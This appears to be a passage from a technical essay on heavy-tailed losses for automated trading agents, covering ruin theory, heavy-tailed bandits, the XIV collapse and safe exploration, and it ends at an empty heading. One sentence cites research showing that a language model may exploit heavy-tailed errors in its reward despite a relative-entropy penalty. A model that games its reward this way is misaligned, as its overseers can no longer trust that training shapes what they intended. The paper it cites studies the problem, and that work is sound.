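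Crypto-assets may have no tail index to measure. *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) rejects a power law for Bitcoin's daily returns whenever the tail contains enough observations. The one period that passed, 2010 to 2015, had only 234. *Scaling and shape of financial returns distributions* (2025) finds power-law tails in the S&P 500 and its shares but not in Bitcoin. Crypto losses can still be severe. *Does the Power-Law Advantage in the Tails Outweigh the Global q-Gaussian Description?* (2026), which fits a different heavy-tailed family, finds markedly heavier tails in cryptocurrencies than in Brazilian shares. *Comparing Bitcoin and Ethereum tail behavior via Q-Q analysis of cryptocurrency returns* (2025) finds that Ethereum has more extreme days than a model fitted to Bitcoin predicts. An owner who needs a loss figure for crypto-assets is probably better off assuming a total loss.

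An agent that funds projects may face losses with much heavier tails than one that trades. Chen and Wang list studies that found a tail index of 0.65 for the sizes of detected frauds at firms, and an index that can be 1 or lower for cost overruns on information technology projects. With indices this low, the average loss may be infinite, so an allocation agent should never commit to covering overruns without a cap.

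### Strategies whose worst loss is not in the record

All four checks need some large losses to work on. A strategy that insures other people against rare events may have none for years.

*Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) makes this point with a simulated fund called Capital Decimation Partners. Each month the fund sold put options on the S&P 500 that expired within three months. These options pay the buyer if the index falls below a set level, here about 7% below its value at the time of sale. Lo ran the strategy on actual prices from January 1992 to December 1999.

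| | Simulated fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |

Lo's monthly figures show that by the end of July 1998, the fund had lost money in only two of 79 months, and never more than 2.8%. An owner could not have estimated a tail index from two losses. The fund then lost 18.3% in August and 16.2% in September, a combined fall of almost a third. It recovered in the next two months and finished the year up 87%, so an owner who looked only at annual returns would have seen nothing wrong. The period did not include a crash like that of October 1987.

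Waiting for more data is impractical for events this rare. Lo calculates that if an event happens in 5% of years, estimating its annual probability with a standard error of one percentage point would take 475 years of observations.

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, proved a more general result. A manager with no skill can reproduce any series of above-market returns, with a probability that depends only on how high the returns are. To gain 10% in a year when interest rates are zero, the manager of a fund of 100 does the following:

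1. The manager picks an event to which option prices give a 9.1% chance, such as the index ending the day below a certain level, and sells 110 contracts that each pay 1 if it happens. Buyers pay 10 for them.
2. The fund now holds 110, exactly enough to pay every buyer. Unlike the enormous bets in the earlier section on stating the limit, this one needs no credit, so a broker has little reason to refuse it.
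3. If the event does not happen, the fund has gained 10%. If it does, the fund has nothing left.

The chance of survival is at least 1/1.1, or 90.9%, because the options are priced fairly or slightly above their true value. After ten such years it is 1/1.1¹⁰, or 38.6%. In general, a manager who wants to multiply the fund by x₁, x₂ and so on, relative to the market, succeeds with probability at least 1/(x₁ × x₂ × …). More modest records are easier to fake, and a manager who adds 2% a year has an 82% chance of lasting ten years.

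Suppose an owner believes that one strategy in ten earns 10% a year above the market and that the rest only imitate it in this way. Ten straight years of that return raise the chance that a given strategy is genuine from 10% to only 22%. Foster and Young note that it hardly matters whether the manager intends to deceive, so the result also applies to a program that found the strategy by searching for high returns.

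*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers based on returns alone, and calls for managers to disclose their positions and strategies. An agent's owner can usually see both, but a list of positions may not be enough. Lo constructed a fund that never sold an option, but bought more of a share as its price fell and sold as it rose, in amounts that mimic the sale of a put option. Its trades looked like an ordinary bet that prices would recover. An owner should therefore run the agent on invented price paths, including a steep fall over several days and an overnight crash, to see how much it loses. This test cannot show how likely a crash is.

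### The collapse of XIV

XIV, a note issued by the bank Credit Suisse and traded on an exchange like a share, showed how much such a strategy can lose. Each day it moved in the opposite direction to an index of futures on the VIX, a measure of how much investors expect share prices to fluctuate. Holders made money as long as markets stayed calm. The facts below come mainly from *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. The court took them from the investors' complaint and had to treat them as true at that stage of the case.

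XIV rose for most of the period from 2010 to 2018, apart from sharp drops in 2011, 2015 and 2016. By early February 2018 it had about $1.9 billion in assets. On Monday 5 February the S&P 500 fell by about 4%, and this happened:

| Time | Indicative value of one note |
|---|---|
| Previous close | $115.55 |
| 4:00 p.m., end of regular trading | $72.59 |
| 4:09 p.m. | about $20 |
| 4:15 p.m. | just over $4 |

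*Inverse VIX ETN Shuts Down* (2018) gives the previous close and reports a 96.3% loss for the day. Credit Suisse ended the notes and paid holders $5.99 per note. Investors lost about $1.8 billion.

The fall was so large mainly because of the products' own trading. *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), explains that issuers of notes like XIV, and of products that made leveraged bets on rising volatility, had to buy VIX futures at the end of any day on which volatility rose. Their purchases pushed the price up further, which forced them to buy still more, and other traders who saw this coming bought ahead of them. The futures market had more than tripled between 2011 and 2017, so the earlier drops were a poor guide to what would happen when so much money was making the same trade. The investors accuse Credit Suisse of engineering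 the collapse, and *VIX Note Investors Denied Appeal Bid In Credit Suisse Suit* (Ruscoe, 2026) reports that the case was still before a judge in March 2026.

According to the complaint, a 4% fall in the S&P 500 should have raised VIX futures prices by 15% to 25%, judging by past data. They rose by nearly 100%. Under the cushion rule, an agent with an account of 95, a floor of 80 and an assumed worst return of −25% could have held 60 of XIV, and would have ended the day with about 37. With an assumed worst return of −100%, it could have held only 15 and would have finished just above its floor.

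A stop-loss order might not have worked either, since most of the fall took place in 15 minutes after regular trading closed. For an hour, the note's published value was also wrong, at about $24 to $27 when the true value was little more than $4. Investors bought over $700 million of XIV in that hour. A program that relied on the published value could have wrongly treated the note as having survived.

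The prospectus had warned holders that the note's long-term expected value was zero. An agent could have learned this by reading the prospectus, but not from prices alone.

### How a learning agent drifts towards selling insurance

An agent can take on hidden risk without seeking it. Suppose it compares two strategies after a year. The first earns 0.5 a month on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The second sells insurance. In 98% of months it earns 1, and in the rest it loses 60, so it loses 0.22 a month on average.

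The insurance strategy has a 78% chance of having no bad month in its first year. In that case its record shows a gain of 1 every month, which beats the honest strategy's average about four times in five. The agent therefore has a 63% chance of preferring the strategy that loses money. If it ranks strategies by Sharpe ratio, the chance rises to 78%, because a record of gains with no variation always ranks first.

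A larger search makes this more likely because it will turn up more strategies of this kind, and correcting for the number of backtests does not help much. Most agents also give more money to strategies that have done well, so the position tends to be largest when the loss comes.

### Learning well under heavy tails

Heavy tails also make average profit harder to estimate, but researchers have good remedies for this. Bubeck and colleagues introduced the heavy-tailed bandit problem in 2013. They assumed only that the average of |X|^h, where X is the payoff, is at most σ^h for some h above 1 and no greater than 2, rather than making the usual assumption that payoffs are bounded or nearly normal. Losses with a tail index of 3 meet this condition with h = 2, while losses with an index of 1.6 need an h below 1.6.

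One extreme payoff can dominate an ordinary average in this setting, so Bubeck and colleagues' algorithms use more robust estimates. A truncated mean leaves out payoffs beyond a cut-off that rises as data accumulates. A median of means splits the payoffs into groups, averages each group and takes the middle average.

With such estimates, an agent can learn about as well as theory allows. When one arm is clearly the best, regret still grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds T, as it does under light tails. But the constant multiplying the logarithm can be very large, because it contains the factor (1/Δ)^(1/(h−1)), where Δ is the gap between two arms' average payoffs. For a gap of 0.1, this factor is 10 if h = 2, 100 if h = 1.5 and 100,000 if h = 1.2. In the worst case over all gaps, regret grows like T^(1/h), which for 10,000 rounds is 100 if h = 2 and 464 if h = 1.5.

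None of this protects the account, as the algorithm in *uniINF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows. The agent suffers the full loss in each round, but the algorithm treats any loss above a threshold as zero when it estimates the arm's quality. With two arms that the agent is equally likely to play, the threshold in the first round is 2, so a loss of 60 would take 60 out of the account without affecting the estimate. The paper's guarantee covers expected regret, and in its model the agent can keep playing however much it has lost.

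For the insurance strategy, a robust estimate can hide the disaster even after it has happened. Suppose the agent trades it for 15 months, gains 1 in 14 of them and loses 60 in the other. The ordinary average is −3.1. If the agent splits the months into five groups of three, four groups average 1 and the fifth averages −19.3, so the median of means is 1. That is the same estimate as before the loss, though an account that started at 100 now holds 54. This is consistent with the theory, because the estimate has a wide margin of error after 15 rounds when payoffs vary this much. An agent that considered this margin would know that it had learned very little, but it would still be far below its floor.

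### The cost of not knowing the tail

Many of these algorithms need h and σ in advance, but the 400 days of data in the example were not enough to tell whether the tail index was 2 or 4. The guarantee no longer applies if the owner sets h too high or σ too low, and overly cautious values make the agent explore far more than it needs to.

Some algorithms work without one or both of h and σ, but their regret can be higher. One that needs h but not σ can add regret of order e^σ, which is about 22,000 for σ = 10. An early algorithm that needs neither, and also handles payoffs that change over time, has worst-case regret of order T^((3−h)/2). For h = 1.5 and 10,000 rounds, this factor is 1,000 instead of 464.

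Chen and colleagues nearly close this gap. Their algorithm does not need h or σ as inputs, and it matches the best possible worst-case regret up to logarithmic factors, whether or not payoffs change over time. This guarantee assumes that the best arm's losses are "truncated non-negative", meaning that for every cut-off M, including zero, the results larger than M in size are losses on average.

This assumption is strange for trading because, with M = 0, it means that the best strategy doesn't make money on average. An owner can avoid this by measuring losses from a target that no strategy beats on average, such as a profit of 5% a month. Even then, the best strategy's extreme results must lean towards losses, which rules out a strategy that usually loses a little and occasionally gains a great deal. Zhao, Ito and Li (2025), in *Heavy-tailed Linear Bandits*, note that the assumption is generally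 difficult to verify in practice. Their algorithm doesn't need the assumption, but its formula contains h, so the owner again has to supply the tail parameter.

A wrong h in the learning algorithm makes the agent slow to find the best strategy or leads it to settle on a worse one. For an owner with a loss limit, a wrong h in the rule that sets positions is more dangerous, because it can cost the whole loss budget in a day. The agent can therefore use robust estimates to choose what to try next, as long as the code that approves its orders counts every loss in full and does not take its worst case from the same estimates.

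## Recomputing ruin when losses are heavy-tailed

An owner who cannot rule out heavy tails has to recalculate the loss budget, because Lundberg's inequality no longer applies. With an average loss of 1 and a safety loading of 20%, keeping the probability of ruin to 1% requires a budget of 26.5 if losses are exponential. If losses follow a power law with a tail index of 2.5, the standard approximation gives a budget of 93, but the exact budget is about 124.

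### Why the adjustment coefficient disappears

The power law in this example is the Lomax distribution, a Pareto distribution shifted so that losses start at zero:

P(Y > x) = (1 + x/1.5)^(−2.5).

Its mean is 1, and its tail index is close to the lowest estimates for the S&P 500 in the previous section.

To find the adjustment coefficient r, the owner must average e^(rY) over all possible losses. The probability density of a loss of size x falls roughly like x^(−3.5), while e^(rx) eventually grows faster than any power of x. Their product grows without limit, so the average is infinite for every positive r. Jasiulewicz and Kordecki have the same problem with Pareto losses, and replace Lundberg's bound with an approximation for large capital.

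If losses are capped, the coefficient exists again, but its value depends on the cap. With income still at 1.2 and a cap of 100, r is about 0.043, and by Lundberg's inequality a budget of 106 guarantees the 1% limit. With a cap of 1,000, r is about 0.0094 and the budget rises to 490, although only one loss in 38,000 is larger than 100.

### The Embrechts–Veraverbeke formula

Paul Embrechts and Noël Veraverbeke published the usual replacement in 1982. For a loss budget u and a safety loading θ,

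ruin probability ≈ (1/θ) × (1/E[Y]) × ∫ P(Y > y) dy,

where the integral runs from u to infinity. The ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as u grows.

A rough derivation shows where the formula comes from. Losses arrive once per unit of time on average, and the agent gains 0.2 per unit of time after losses. At time t it therefore typically has u + 0.2t left, and a single loss must exceed that amount to ruin it. Adding up the chances over all times gives

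∫ P(Y > u + 0.2t) dt = 5 × ∫ P(Y > y) dy,

with t running from zero and y from u. For the Lomax loss this equals 5(1 + u/1.5)^(−1.5). The exponent is 1.5 instead of 2.5 because the agent faces the danger for ever, and a larger budget protects it for longer as well as against larger losses.

Korshunov (2016) states in *On subexponential tails for the maxima* that, for heavy-tailed losses, the formula is correct exactly when the integral, treated as the tail of a distribution, is subexponential. Pareto losses with a finite mean meet this condition.

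The table compares the formula with the exponential case. The last column gives the exact ruin probability for the Lomax loss, computed by numerical integration.

| Loss budget | Exponential losses | Lomax losses, formula | Lomax losses, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0% | 9.2% | 20% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| 93 | 0.000015% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 437 | practically zero | 0.1% | 0.11% |

The formula counts only ruin by one very large loss, but at small budgets several moderate losses in a row can also ruin the agent. At a budget of 20, the formula therefore gives less than half the true probability of ruin. By the formula, limiting that probability to 0.1% requires a budget of 437, compared with 40 for exponential losses. The formula is nearly right at 437, and the exact requirement is about 470.

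Reducing the probability of ruin further takes much more additional budget with Lomax losses than with exponential losses. Every additional 14 units of budget divide the probability by ten when losses are exponential, but the owner has to multiply the budget by about 4.6 to get the same reduction when they are Lomax.

Higher profits also reduce the risk of ruin less when losses are heavy-tailed, so an agent can't rely on a good strategy to make up for a heavy tail. Doubling the safety loading to 40% halves the ruin probability in the formula. With exponential losses and a budget of 26.5, the same change would cut it by a factor of 27.

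The required budget depends most on the tail index, which is the number the owner knows least about. With the mean loss held at 1, the formula gives a budget of 43 for a 1% limit if the index is 3, and 499 if it is 2. The 400 days of data in the previous section were not enough to distinguish an index of 2 from one of 4. For an index of 4, the formula gives 21, which is less than the budget required for exponential losses, even though the Lomax losses have a larger variance and a heavier tail. The approximation does not work at budgets this small, so the owner should simulate instead.

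For a limit that covers a fixed period, Korshunov's version of the formula stops the integral at u + 0.2T, where T is the length of the period. By this formula, an owner who wants at most a 1% chance of ruin during the first 250 losses needs a budget of about 64. With a budget of 93, nearly half of the lifetime risk of ruin falls within those 250 losses.

### How ruin happens

With light-tailed losses, the agent in the earlier example needs about 100 unusually large and frequent losses to use up a budget of 20. Korshunov proves that ruin from heavy-tailed losses instead follows the principle of a single big jump. If the budget is large and ruin occurs, the account most likely grew at its normal rate until one loss exceeded the whole budget plus everything the agent had earned.

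For the Lomax loss and a budget of 93, about half of such ruins come after the first 277 losses, when the agent is typically ahead by 55 or more. Its earlier profits and daily results don't predict the ruin. A rule that cuts positions after a run of bad days would do little here, because no such run precedes the ruin.

With Lomax losses, the final loss also goes far past the floor. At a budget of 93, half of the single-loss ruins end more than 55 below the floor, and the average is about 189 below. Both figures grow in proportion to the budget, so a larger budget makes breaches rarer but larger. With exponential losses, a ruined agent ends on average 1 below the floor, whatever the budget.

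A promise to rescue the agent cut the ruin probability from 3.0% to 2.5% in the earlier light-tailed example, but it helps even less here. Suppose the owner becomes less willing to pay as the shortfall grows, and would never cover an enormous one. Aurzada and Buck show that for heavy-tailed losses and large budgets, the ruin probability is then the same with or without the promise. This is because almost all of the shortfalls are too large for the owner to be willing to cover.

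### The exploration exponent falls to zero

Riou and colleagues measure a strategy's safety in the survival bandit by the exponent γ, the smallest ratio of Kullback–Leibler divergence to average loss, among all payoff distributions that lose money on average.

To see why γ is zero for heavy-tailed losses, suppose the strategy earns 1.2 each round and then takes one Lomax loss, so that it makes 0.2 on average. We then change the distribution by making losses above some level t more common, until the strategy loses 1 per round on average. Because this average loss is 1, the ratio equals the relative entropy.

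| Level t | True chance of a loss above t | Chance after the change | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 138 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 11.5 million | 1 in 1,390 | 0.0058 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3.6 billion | 1 in 13,900 | 0.0008 |

The relative entropy of the change falls as the level t rises. Losses above t are so large that adding only about 0.72/t to their probability turns the profit into a loss. The relative entropy is roughly this added probability times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of such losses has increased. Under a power law, the logarithm grows only like ln t, so the product shrinks towards zero. If the losses were exponential, the logarithm would grow in proportion to t and cancel the 1/t. The exponent for exponential losses with the same timing is 0.314, the adjustment coefficient from the earlier section.

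*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result that the mean of a heavy-tailed distribution can be raised to any level by a change with arbitrarily small relative entropy. The paper uses this result to show that a relative-entropy penalty in language-model training may not stop a model from exploiting heavy-tailed errors in its reward.

A profitable strategy with heavy-tailed losses has an exponent of zero, but its ruin probability still falls as the budget grows. It falls as a power of the budget, which is slower than any exponential. A strategy that loses money on average also has an exponent of zero, so an owner cannot use the exponent to decide which strategies deserve a share of the budget.

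Riou and colleagues' theorems do not cover this case, because they assume that every payoff lies between −1 and 1. Their fixed-share policies also depend on that assumption. If four strategies each have a share of 5 and one loses 60 in a single round, that loss uses up all four shares. The shares isolate the strategies from each other only if something else caps the size of a single loss.

Even if the shares did isolate the four strategies from each other, a single good one would have to survive on a quarter of the budget. For Lomax losses and a large budget, this multiplies the ruin probability by 4^1.5, or 8.

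### Investing the loss budget

A power law can also appear when every trading loss is light-tailed. Suppose the agent trades futures in fixed amounts and keeps its loss budget in an index fund instead of cash. Pergamenshchikov and Zeitouny (2010), in *Ruin probability in the presence of risky investments*, study an insurer that does this. The fund has an average return of a and a volatility of σ, and its price moves continuously. They prove that for a large budget u the ruin probability is of the order of

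u^(−β), where β = 2a/σ² − 1,

provided that β is positive and the trading losses have a finite moment slightly above the β-th. Exponential losses always satisfy this. The result does not even require the trading income to exceed the trading losses, because the fund's growth can make up the difference.

The same exponent appeared in the section on position sizes, where an agent that bets half the Kelly amount has a probability of a³ of ever falling to a fraction a of its starting wealth. With a return of 8%, a volatility of 20% and cash earning nothing, putting the whole budget in the fund is exactly half Kelly, and β is 3. A long fall in the market can shrink the budget until an ordinary trading loss is enough to wipe it out. This kind of ruin gives some warning, because the fund has to fall a long way first, and the agent could move what is left into cash.

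At 30% volatility, β drops to 0.78. At 40% or more, β is zero or negative, and ruin is certain however large the budget. Pergamenshchikov and Zeitouny prove this for σ² ≥ 2a, which means betting at least twice the Kelly amount. They assume that trading losses are unbounded and have a finite moment of some positive order.

If the trading losses are heavy-tailed, they may determine the power instead. Hult and Lindskog (2008), in *Ruin probabilities under general investments and heavy-tailed claims*, consider ruin within a fixed period, such as a year. They assume that investments alone cannot ruin the company and are very unlikely to bring it close to ruin. The ruin probability then falls with the same power as the tail of the trading losses, and the investment strategy changes only the constant in front. With a tail index of 2.5 and the whole budget in a fund that returns 8%, their formula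 gives a constant of 0.99 at a volatility of 20% and 1.30 at 40%. Doubling the volatility therefore makes ruin within the year about 30% more likely, although over an unlimited period a volatility of 40% can make ruin certain.

Safe interest has the opposite effect. In Jasiulewicz and Kordecki's approximation, with 5% annual interest and a tail index of 2.5, the tenth year adds only 30% as much to the ruin probability as it would without interest. By then the budget has grown, so a loss has to be larger to exhaust it.

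These results describe very large budgets, and relying on them for realistic budgets can lead to bad decisions. In *Exact solution of the ruin problem with proportional investments*, Promyslov, Romanov and Yurieva (2026) found a formula that holds at every budget when trading losses are exponentially distributed. Their main example has ten losses a year, with an average size of 1, and an income of 11 a year. A fixed share of the reserve is in an asset with an average return of 9% and a volatility of 25%, and the rest earns 2%. They then looked for the share that makes ruin least likely.

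| Reserve, in average losses | Best share, power-law formula | Best share, exact | Ruin probability with the formula's share | Lowest possible ruin probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 54% | 24% | 0.87% | 0.54% |
| 60 | 37% | 14% | 0.017% | 0.006% |

The power-law formula in this comparison already includes the correct constant, but it is inaccurate here because the power law holds only at much larger reserves. With 24% in the risky asset, it becomes accurate well above 556 average losses, about 16 times the reserve of 35. This threshold is higher at lower volatility, so the formula is least reliable for the cautious strategies the owner should be considering. When Promyslov and colleagues varied the income, volatility, return and number of losses, the formula's share was always between 1.6 and 4 times the exact one.

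The exact best share to invest is still above zero, because a moderate investment adds to average income and helps the reserve grow beyond the level at which ordinary losses are dangerous. This share falls towards zero as the reserve grows.

Making trades smaller is a poor substitute for choosing the right share of the reserve to put in the risky asset. Promyslov and colleagues replaced each loss with twenty losses a twentieth of the size, keeping the reserve at 35 and the income at 11 a year. With 30% of the reserve in the risky asset, the ruin probability fell from 0.56% to about one in ten quintillion. With all of it in the risky asset, the probability fell from 3.4% to about one in 1.4 million. Many small losses average out, but a reserve held entirely in the risky asset still rises and falls with it.

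### When spreading the risk makes it worse

For most financial assets, spreading the same total stake over more strategies makes a very large loss less likely. Suppose the agent divides a stake equally among n independent strategies whose losses have the same tail index α. By the property of subexponential losses described in the first section, a very large total loss usually comes from one strategy. That strategy holds 1/n of the stake, so its loss per unit staked must be n times as large to produce the same total loss, but any of the n strategies could suffer it. The chance of a very large loss therefore changes by a factor of about n^(1−α).

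| Tail index | Chance of a very large loss with four strategies, compared with one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1/16 |
| 2.5 | 1/8 |
| 1.5 | 1/2 |
| 1 | about the same |
| 0.65 | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |

Spreading exposure stops helping at a tail index of 1, where the mean loss becomes infinite. For Pareto losses with an index of 1 or below, Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) proved in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that spreading raises the chance of exceeding every level above the smallest possible loss, including moderate ones. They call this a diversification penalty.

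An example with two strategies shows why. Let each strategy's loss follow a Pareto distribution with index 1, so that it is at least 1 and exceeds any larger x with probability 1/x. An agent that puts its whole stake in one strategy loses more than 20 with probability 5%. Now suppose it splits the stake equally between the two.

1. The agent loses half of each strategy's loss. Since each loss is at least 1, the total reaches 20 whenever either loss is 39 or more.
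2. Each loss reaches 39 with probability 1/39, so at least one of them does with probability 2/39 − 1/39², or 5.06%. This is already more than 5%.
3. The total can also exceed 20 when both losses are fairly large but below 39, for example 25 and 20. Including these cases brings the probability to 5.46%.

The same argument works at any level above 1. Chen and colleagues extend it to unequal stakes, any number of strategies and lower tail indices. They also allow for strategies that lose money only when a rare event occurs, which is closer to how a trading agent would incur such losses.

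The result requires the total stake to stay the same, since adding strategies on top of existing ones raises the risk simply by increasing the stake. The losses must also have the same distribution and be either independent or negatively dependent, in the sense that a small loss on one strategy makes small losses on the others less likely.

The most important condition is that the mean is infinite. With a finite mean, the spread portfolio has the same average loss as a single strategy, so it can't be more likely to exceed some levels without being less likely to exceed others. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2026) shows that spreading always makes the portfolio more likely to exceed very small loss levels, because any one of the strategies can cause a loss that large. When the mean is finite, spreading also makes losses less variable. For some infinite-mean losses, it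 makes the portfolio more likely to exceed every level, with no compensating benefit. The paper also covers strategies with different loss distributions, by comparing the spread portfolio with one that puts the whole stake on a single strategy chosen at random.

An infinite mean is not enough by itself, however. Liu and Mao (2026), in *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions*, study losses that accumulate over time. Let N(y) be the expected number of losses larger than y in a unit of time. If income is steady, spreading raises the chance of exceeding every level over every period, whatever the split, exactly when

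N(1/(x + y)) ≤ N(1/x) + N(1/y) for all positive x and y.

Pareto losses with an index of 1 or below satisfy this condition. But Liu and Mao show that changing only the moderate losses can break it without changing the tail, so an estimate of the tail index cannot establish whether the condition holds. They also construct a case in which the penalty is absent over a short period but appears over longer ones.

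When the condition holds, spreading a fixed stake never lowers the probability of ruin within any set period and can raise it. For such losses, a limit on the probability of ruin over an unlimited period cannot be met, because no steady income covers an infinite average loss and ruin is eventually certain.

Researchers disagree about how often this matters. Chen and Wang list many tail index estimates at or below 1, including about 0.7 for wind damage and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, while their range for earthquake losses is 0.6 to 1.5. The analysis of banks' operational losses found an index below 1 in six of eight business lines, but only two were significantly below 1 at the 95% level, so the evidence is weaker than it first looks. For ordinary asset returns, Chen and Wang accept that the mean is finite, so an agent that trades shares should spread its stake.

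The ceiling on every real loss, discussed in the first section, makes the mean finite, so spreading must help at some loss levels, but not necessarily at the level the owner cares about. If no loss can exceed 1,000 in the example with two strategies, the chance of losing more than 20 is still 5.46% with two strategies and 5% with one, because cutting a loss of 5,000 to 1,000 still leaves the total above 20. The ceiling matters only when it is less than about twice the budget, or about n times the budget for n strategies.

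An owner should therefore compare the largest possible loss with the budget. An agent that buys four shares outright can lose no more than it paid, and spreading its money across them protects it. But an agent that promises to cover a quarter of the cost overruns on each of four software projects may be more likely to exhaust its budget than one that covers all the overruns on a single project.

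## Limiting exploration when a single loss has no upper bound

An agent that sells a share short borrows it, sells it, and must later buy it back at whatever it then costs. Because the price can rise without limit, so can the loss. The agent can guarantee a drawdown limit on every price path only if its worst possible loss does not exceed the cushion, and no short position of any size meets that condition. Halving the position halves the loss at every price, but a price rise twice as large would still break the limit.

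The table shows the test for an account of 95 with a floor of 80, which leaves a cushion of 15. A call option is the right to buy at a set price, and a put option is the right to sell at a set price.

| Position | Worst possible loss | Largest size that is safe on every path |
|---|---|---|
| Share bought without borrowing | The price paid | 15 worth of shares |
| Call option bought | The price paid | 15 worth of options |
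| Put option sold | The set price minus the income from the sale, if the share price cannot go below zero | As many as bring the total worst loss to 15 |
| Call option sold | No limit | Zero |
| Share sold short | No limit | Zero |

Hsieh assumes that returns lie in a known, bounded set, so his theorem does not cover unlimited losses, but the same reasoning applies to them. An owner who accepts a small chance of breaching the limit can allow some short selling, but the permitted size then depends on an estimate of the tail of the loss distribution.

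The nickel market in March 2022 is an example of how far a price can move against short sellers. Zimbidis and Sircar (2026) explain in *Negative Oil & Nickel Squeeze* that some producers had sold futures on the London Metal Exchange to protect against a falling price, but the exchange did not accept their grade of nickel for delivery. When the price rose, short sellers bought contracts back, which pushed the price higher. It reached $101,365 a ton on 8 March before the exchange suspended trading and cancelled that day's trades. At that peak, an agent that had sold at $25,000 a ton would have been losing about three times the original value of its position.

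### The Heaven or Hell problem

When a single try can do unlimited damage, no learning method, including trying each strategy briefly, can guarantee a good result without some further assumption. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions leads to high rewards forever, the other leads to low rewards forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which before it acts. Whatever method the agent uses to choose, some assignment of outcomes to actions gives it at least an even chance of getting the low rewards.

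Most research avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, for example because someone periodically resets it. Some papers effectively avoid it by comparing the agent's performance only with the best result still possible after its own errors. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell would count as successful by that standard, because nothing it could do there would earn more. The same reasoning applies to a trading agent with an empty account.

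Other researchers give the agent some knowledge in advance. Conservative bandits start with a safe default arm, though they also need bounded payoffs. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes earlier work in which the agent knows a strictly safe policy from the start, observes its safety costs and periodically returns to its starting point. A trading agent may meet the first two conditions but not the third, because its account isn't refilled after a loss.

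The agent can also ask a mentor for help when a situation is unlike any it has seen. Plaut and colleagues prove that such an agent can come close to the mentor's performance while asking less and less often, even if some errors are irreversible. For a trading agent, the mentor could be a person who decides on trades in unusual markets. But the guarantee is only relative to the mentor's performance, and the mentor can also misjudge such markets.

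### Doing nothing in unfamiliar conditions

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. In each round, the agent sees an input x, a list of n numbers that describes the situation. For a trading agent, these might be volatility, trading volume and interest rates, each measured as a deviation from normal. The agent can abstain, which always pays 0, or commit and follow a policy it already has. Committing pays at most 1 on average but can lose any amount. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about what committing would have paid.

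The point x = 0 represents fully familiar conditions, and the distance from it, ‖x‖, measures how unfamiliar current conditions are. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing is profitable on average at x = 0 and that its average payoff changes by at most L per unit of distance. Payoffs vary around that average with noise whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The inputs are independent draws from one distribution.

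Their first theorem shows why the agent cannot simply commit once to see what happens. Suppose committing pays 1 − L‖x‖ on average, and ‖x‖ has an infinite mean. If the agent always commits in the first round, its expected regret is at least

L × E[‖x‖] − 1,

which is infinite. Abstaining for a fixed number of rounds first does not help, and neither does committing with some fixed probability. Standard bandit algorithms fail in this way because they begin by trying every arm. The infinite figure does depend on the infinite mean, which ordinary asset returns probably do not have. With a finite mean, one blind commit has a finite expected cost, but it can still use up any loss budget.

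The second theorem shows that caution also has limits. Suppose every input lies at distance T, where T is the number of rounds, and committing always gives a reward of 1 in a good world and 1 − LT in a bad one. The agent sees only zeros until it first commits, so its chance p of ever committing is the same in both worlds.

- In the bad world, a single commit costs LT − 1, so expected regret is at least p(LT − 1).
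- In the good world, never committing costs T, so expected regret is at least (1 − p)T.

With T = 1,000 and L = 0.5, these figures are 499p and 1,000(1 − p), and the larger is at least about 333 for any p. This minimum grows in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee that regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm is for the cases in between, where some inputs are familiar enough to try:

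1. The agent sets a trusted region that contains every input within a distance of ln T from the origin, and always abstains outside it.
2. It divides the region into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)). Inputs in the same cube have similar average payoffs.
3. Inside the region, it commits unless earlier results from the same cube show, with a margin for error, that committing there loses money on average. It then abstains in that cube for good.

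Expected regret is at most of the order of

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise. The first term is the cost of learning inside the region, and the second is the profit the agent may miss by abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, regret per round shrinks to zero, even if the mean distance is infinite. But it can shrink very slowly. The power of T in the first term is 2/3 when one number describes the situation and 11/12 when ten do. When inputs are heavy-tailed, the second term is almost proportional to T.

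Liaw and Plaut tested the cautious algorithm in simulations of up to 500,000 rounds. Each input was a single number x, drawn from either a normal distribution or a Cauchy distribution, which has a tail index of 1. When committing always paid 1, a standard UCB algorithm did well with both distributions. When committing paid 1 − |x|, UCB still did well with normal inputs but had enormous regret with Cauchy ones. The largest |x| among 500,000 Cauchy inputs is typically several hundred thousand, so committing on that input can lose as much as the agent could earn in several hundred thousand of its best rounds. The cautious algorithm did well in all four settings.

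However, an agent with low long-run regret can still exceed a loss budget. One example is the simulation with normal inputs (variance 5) and a payoff of 1 − |x|, run for only 10,000 rounds, or about 40 years of daily trading. With the standard constant in the margin for error, the agent needs about 83 commits to rule out a cube where the average payoff is −1. By a rough calculation, it ends about 5,000 below where it started, when it can earn at most 1 per round on average. Over 500,000 rounds it would finish well ahead, but only after losing thousands. The model lets it continue however much it has lost. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the agent can recover from any error in their model if it has enough rounds left.

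### How well a trading agent fits the assumptions

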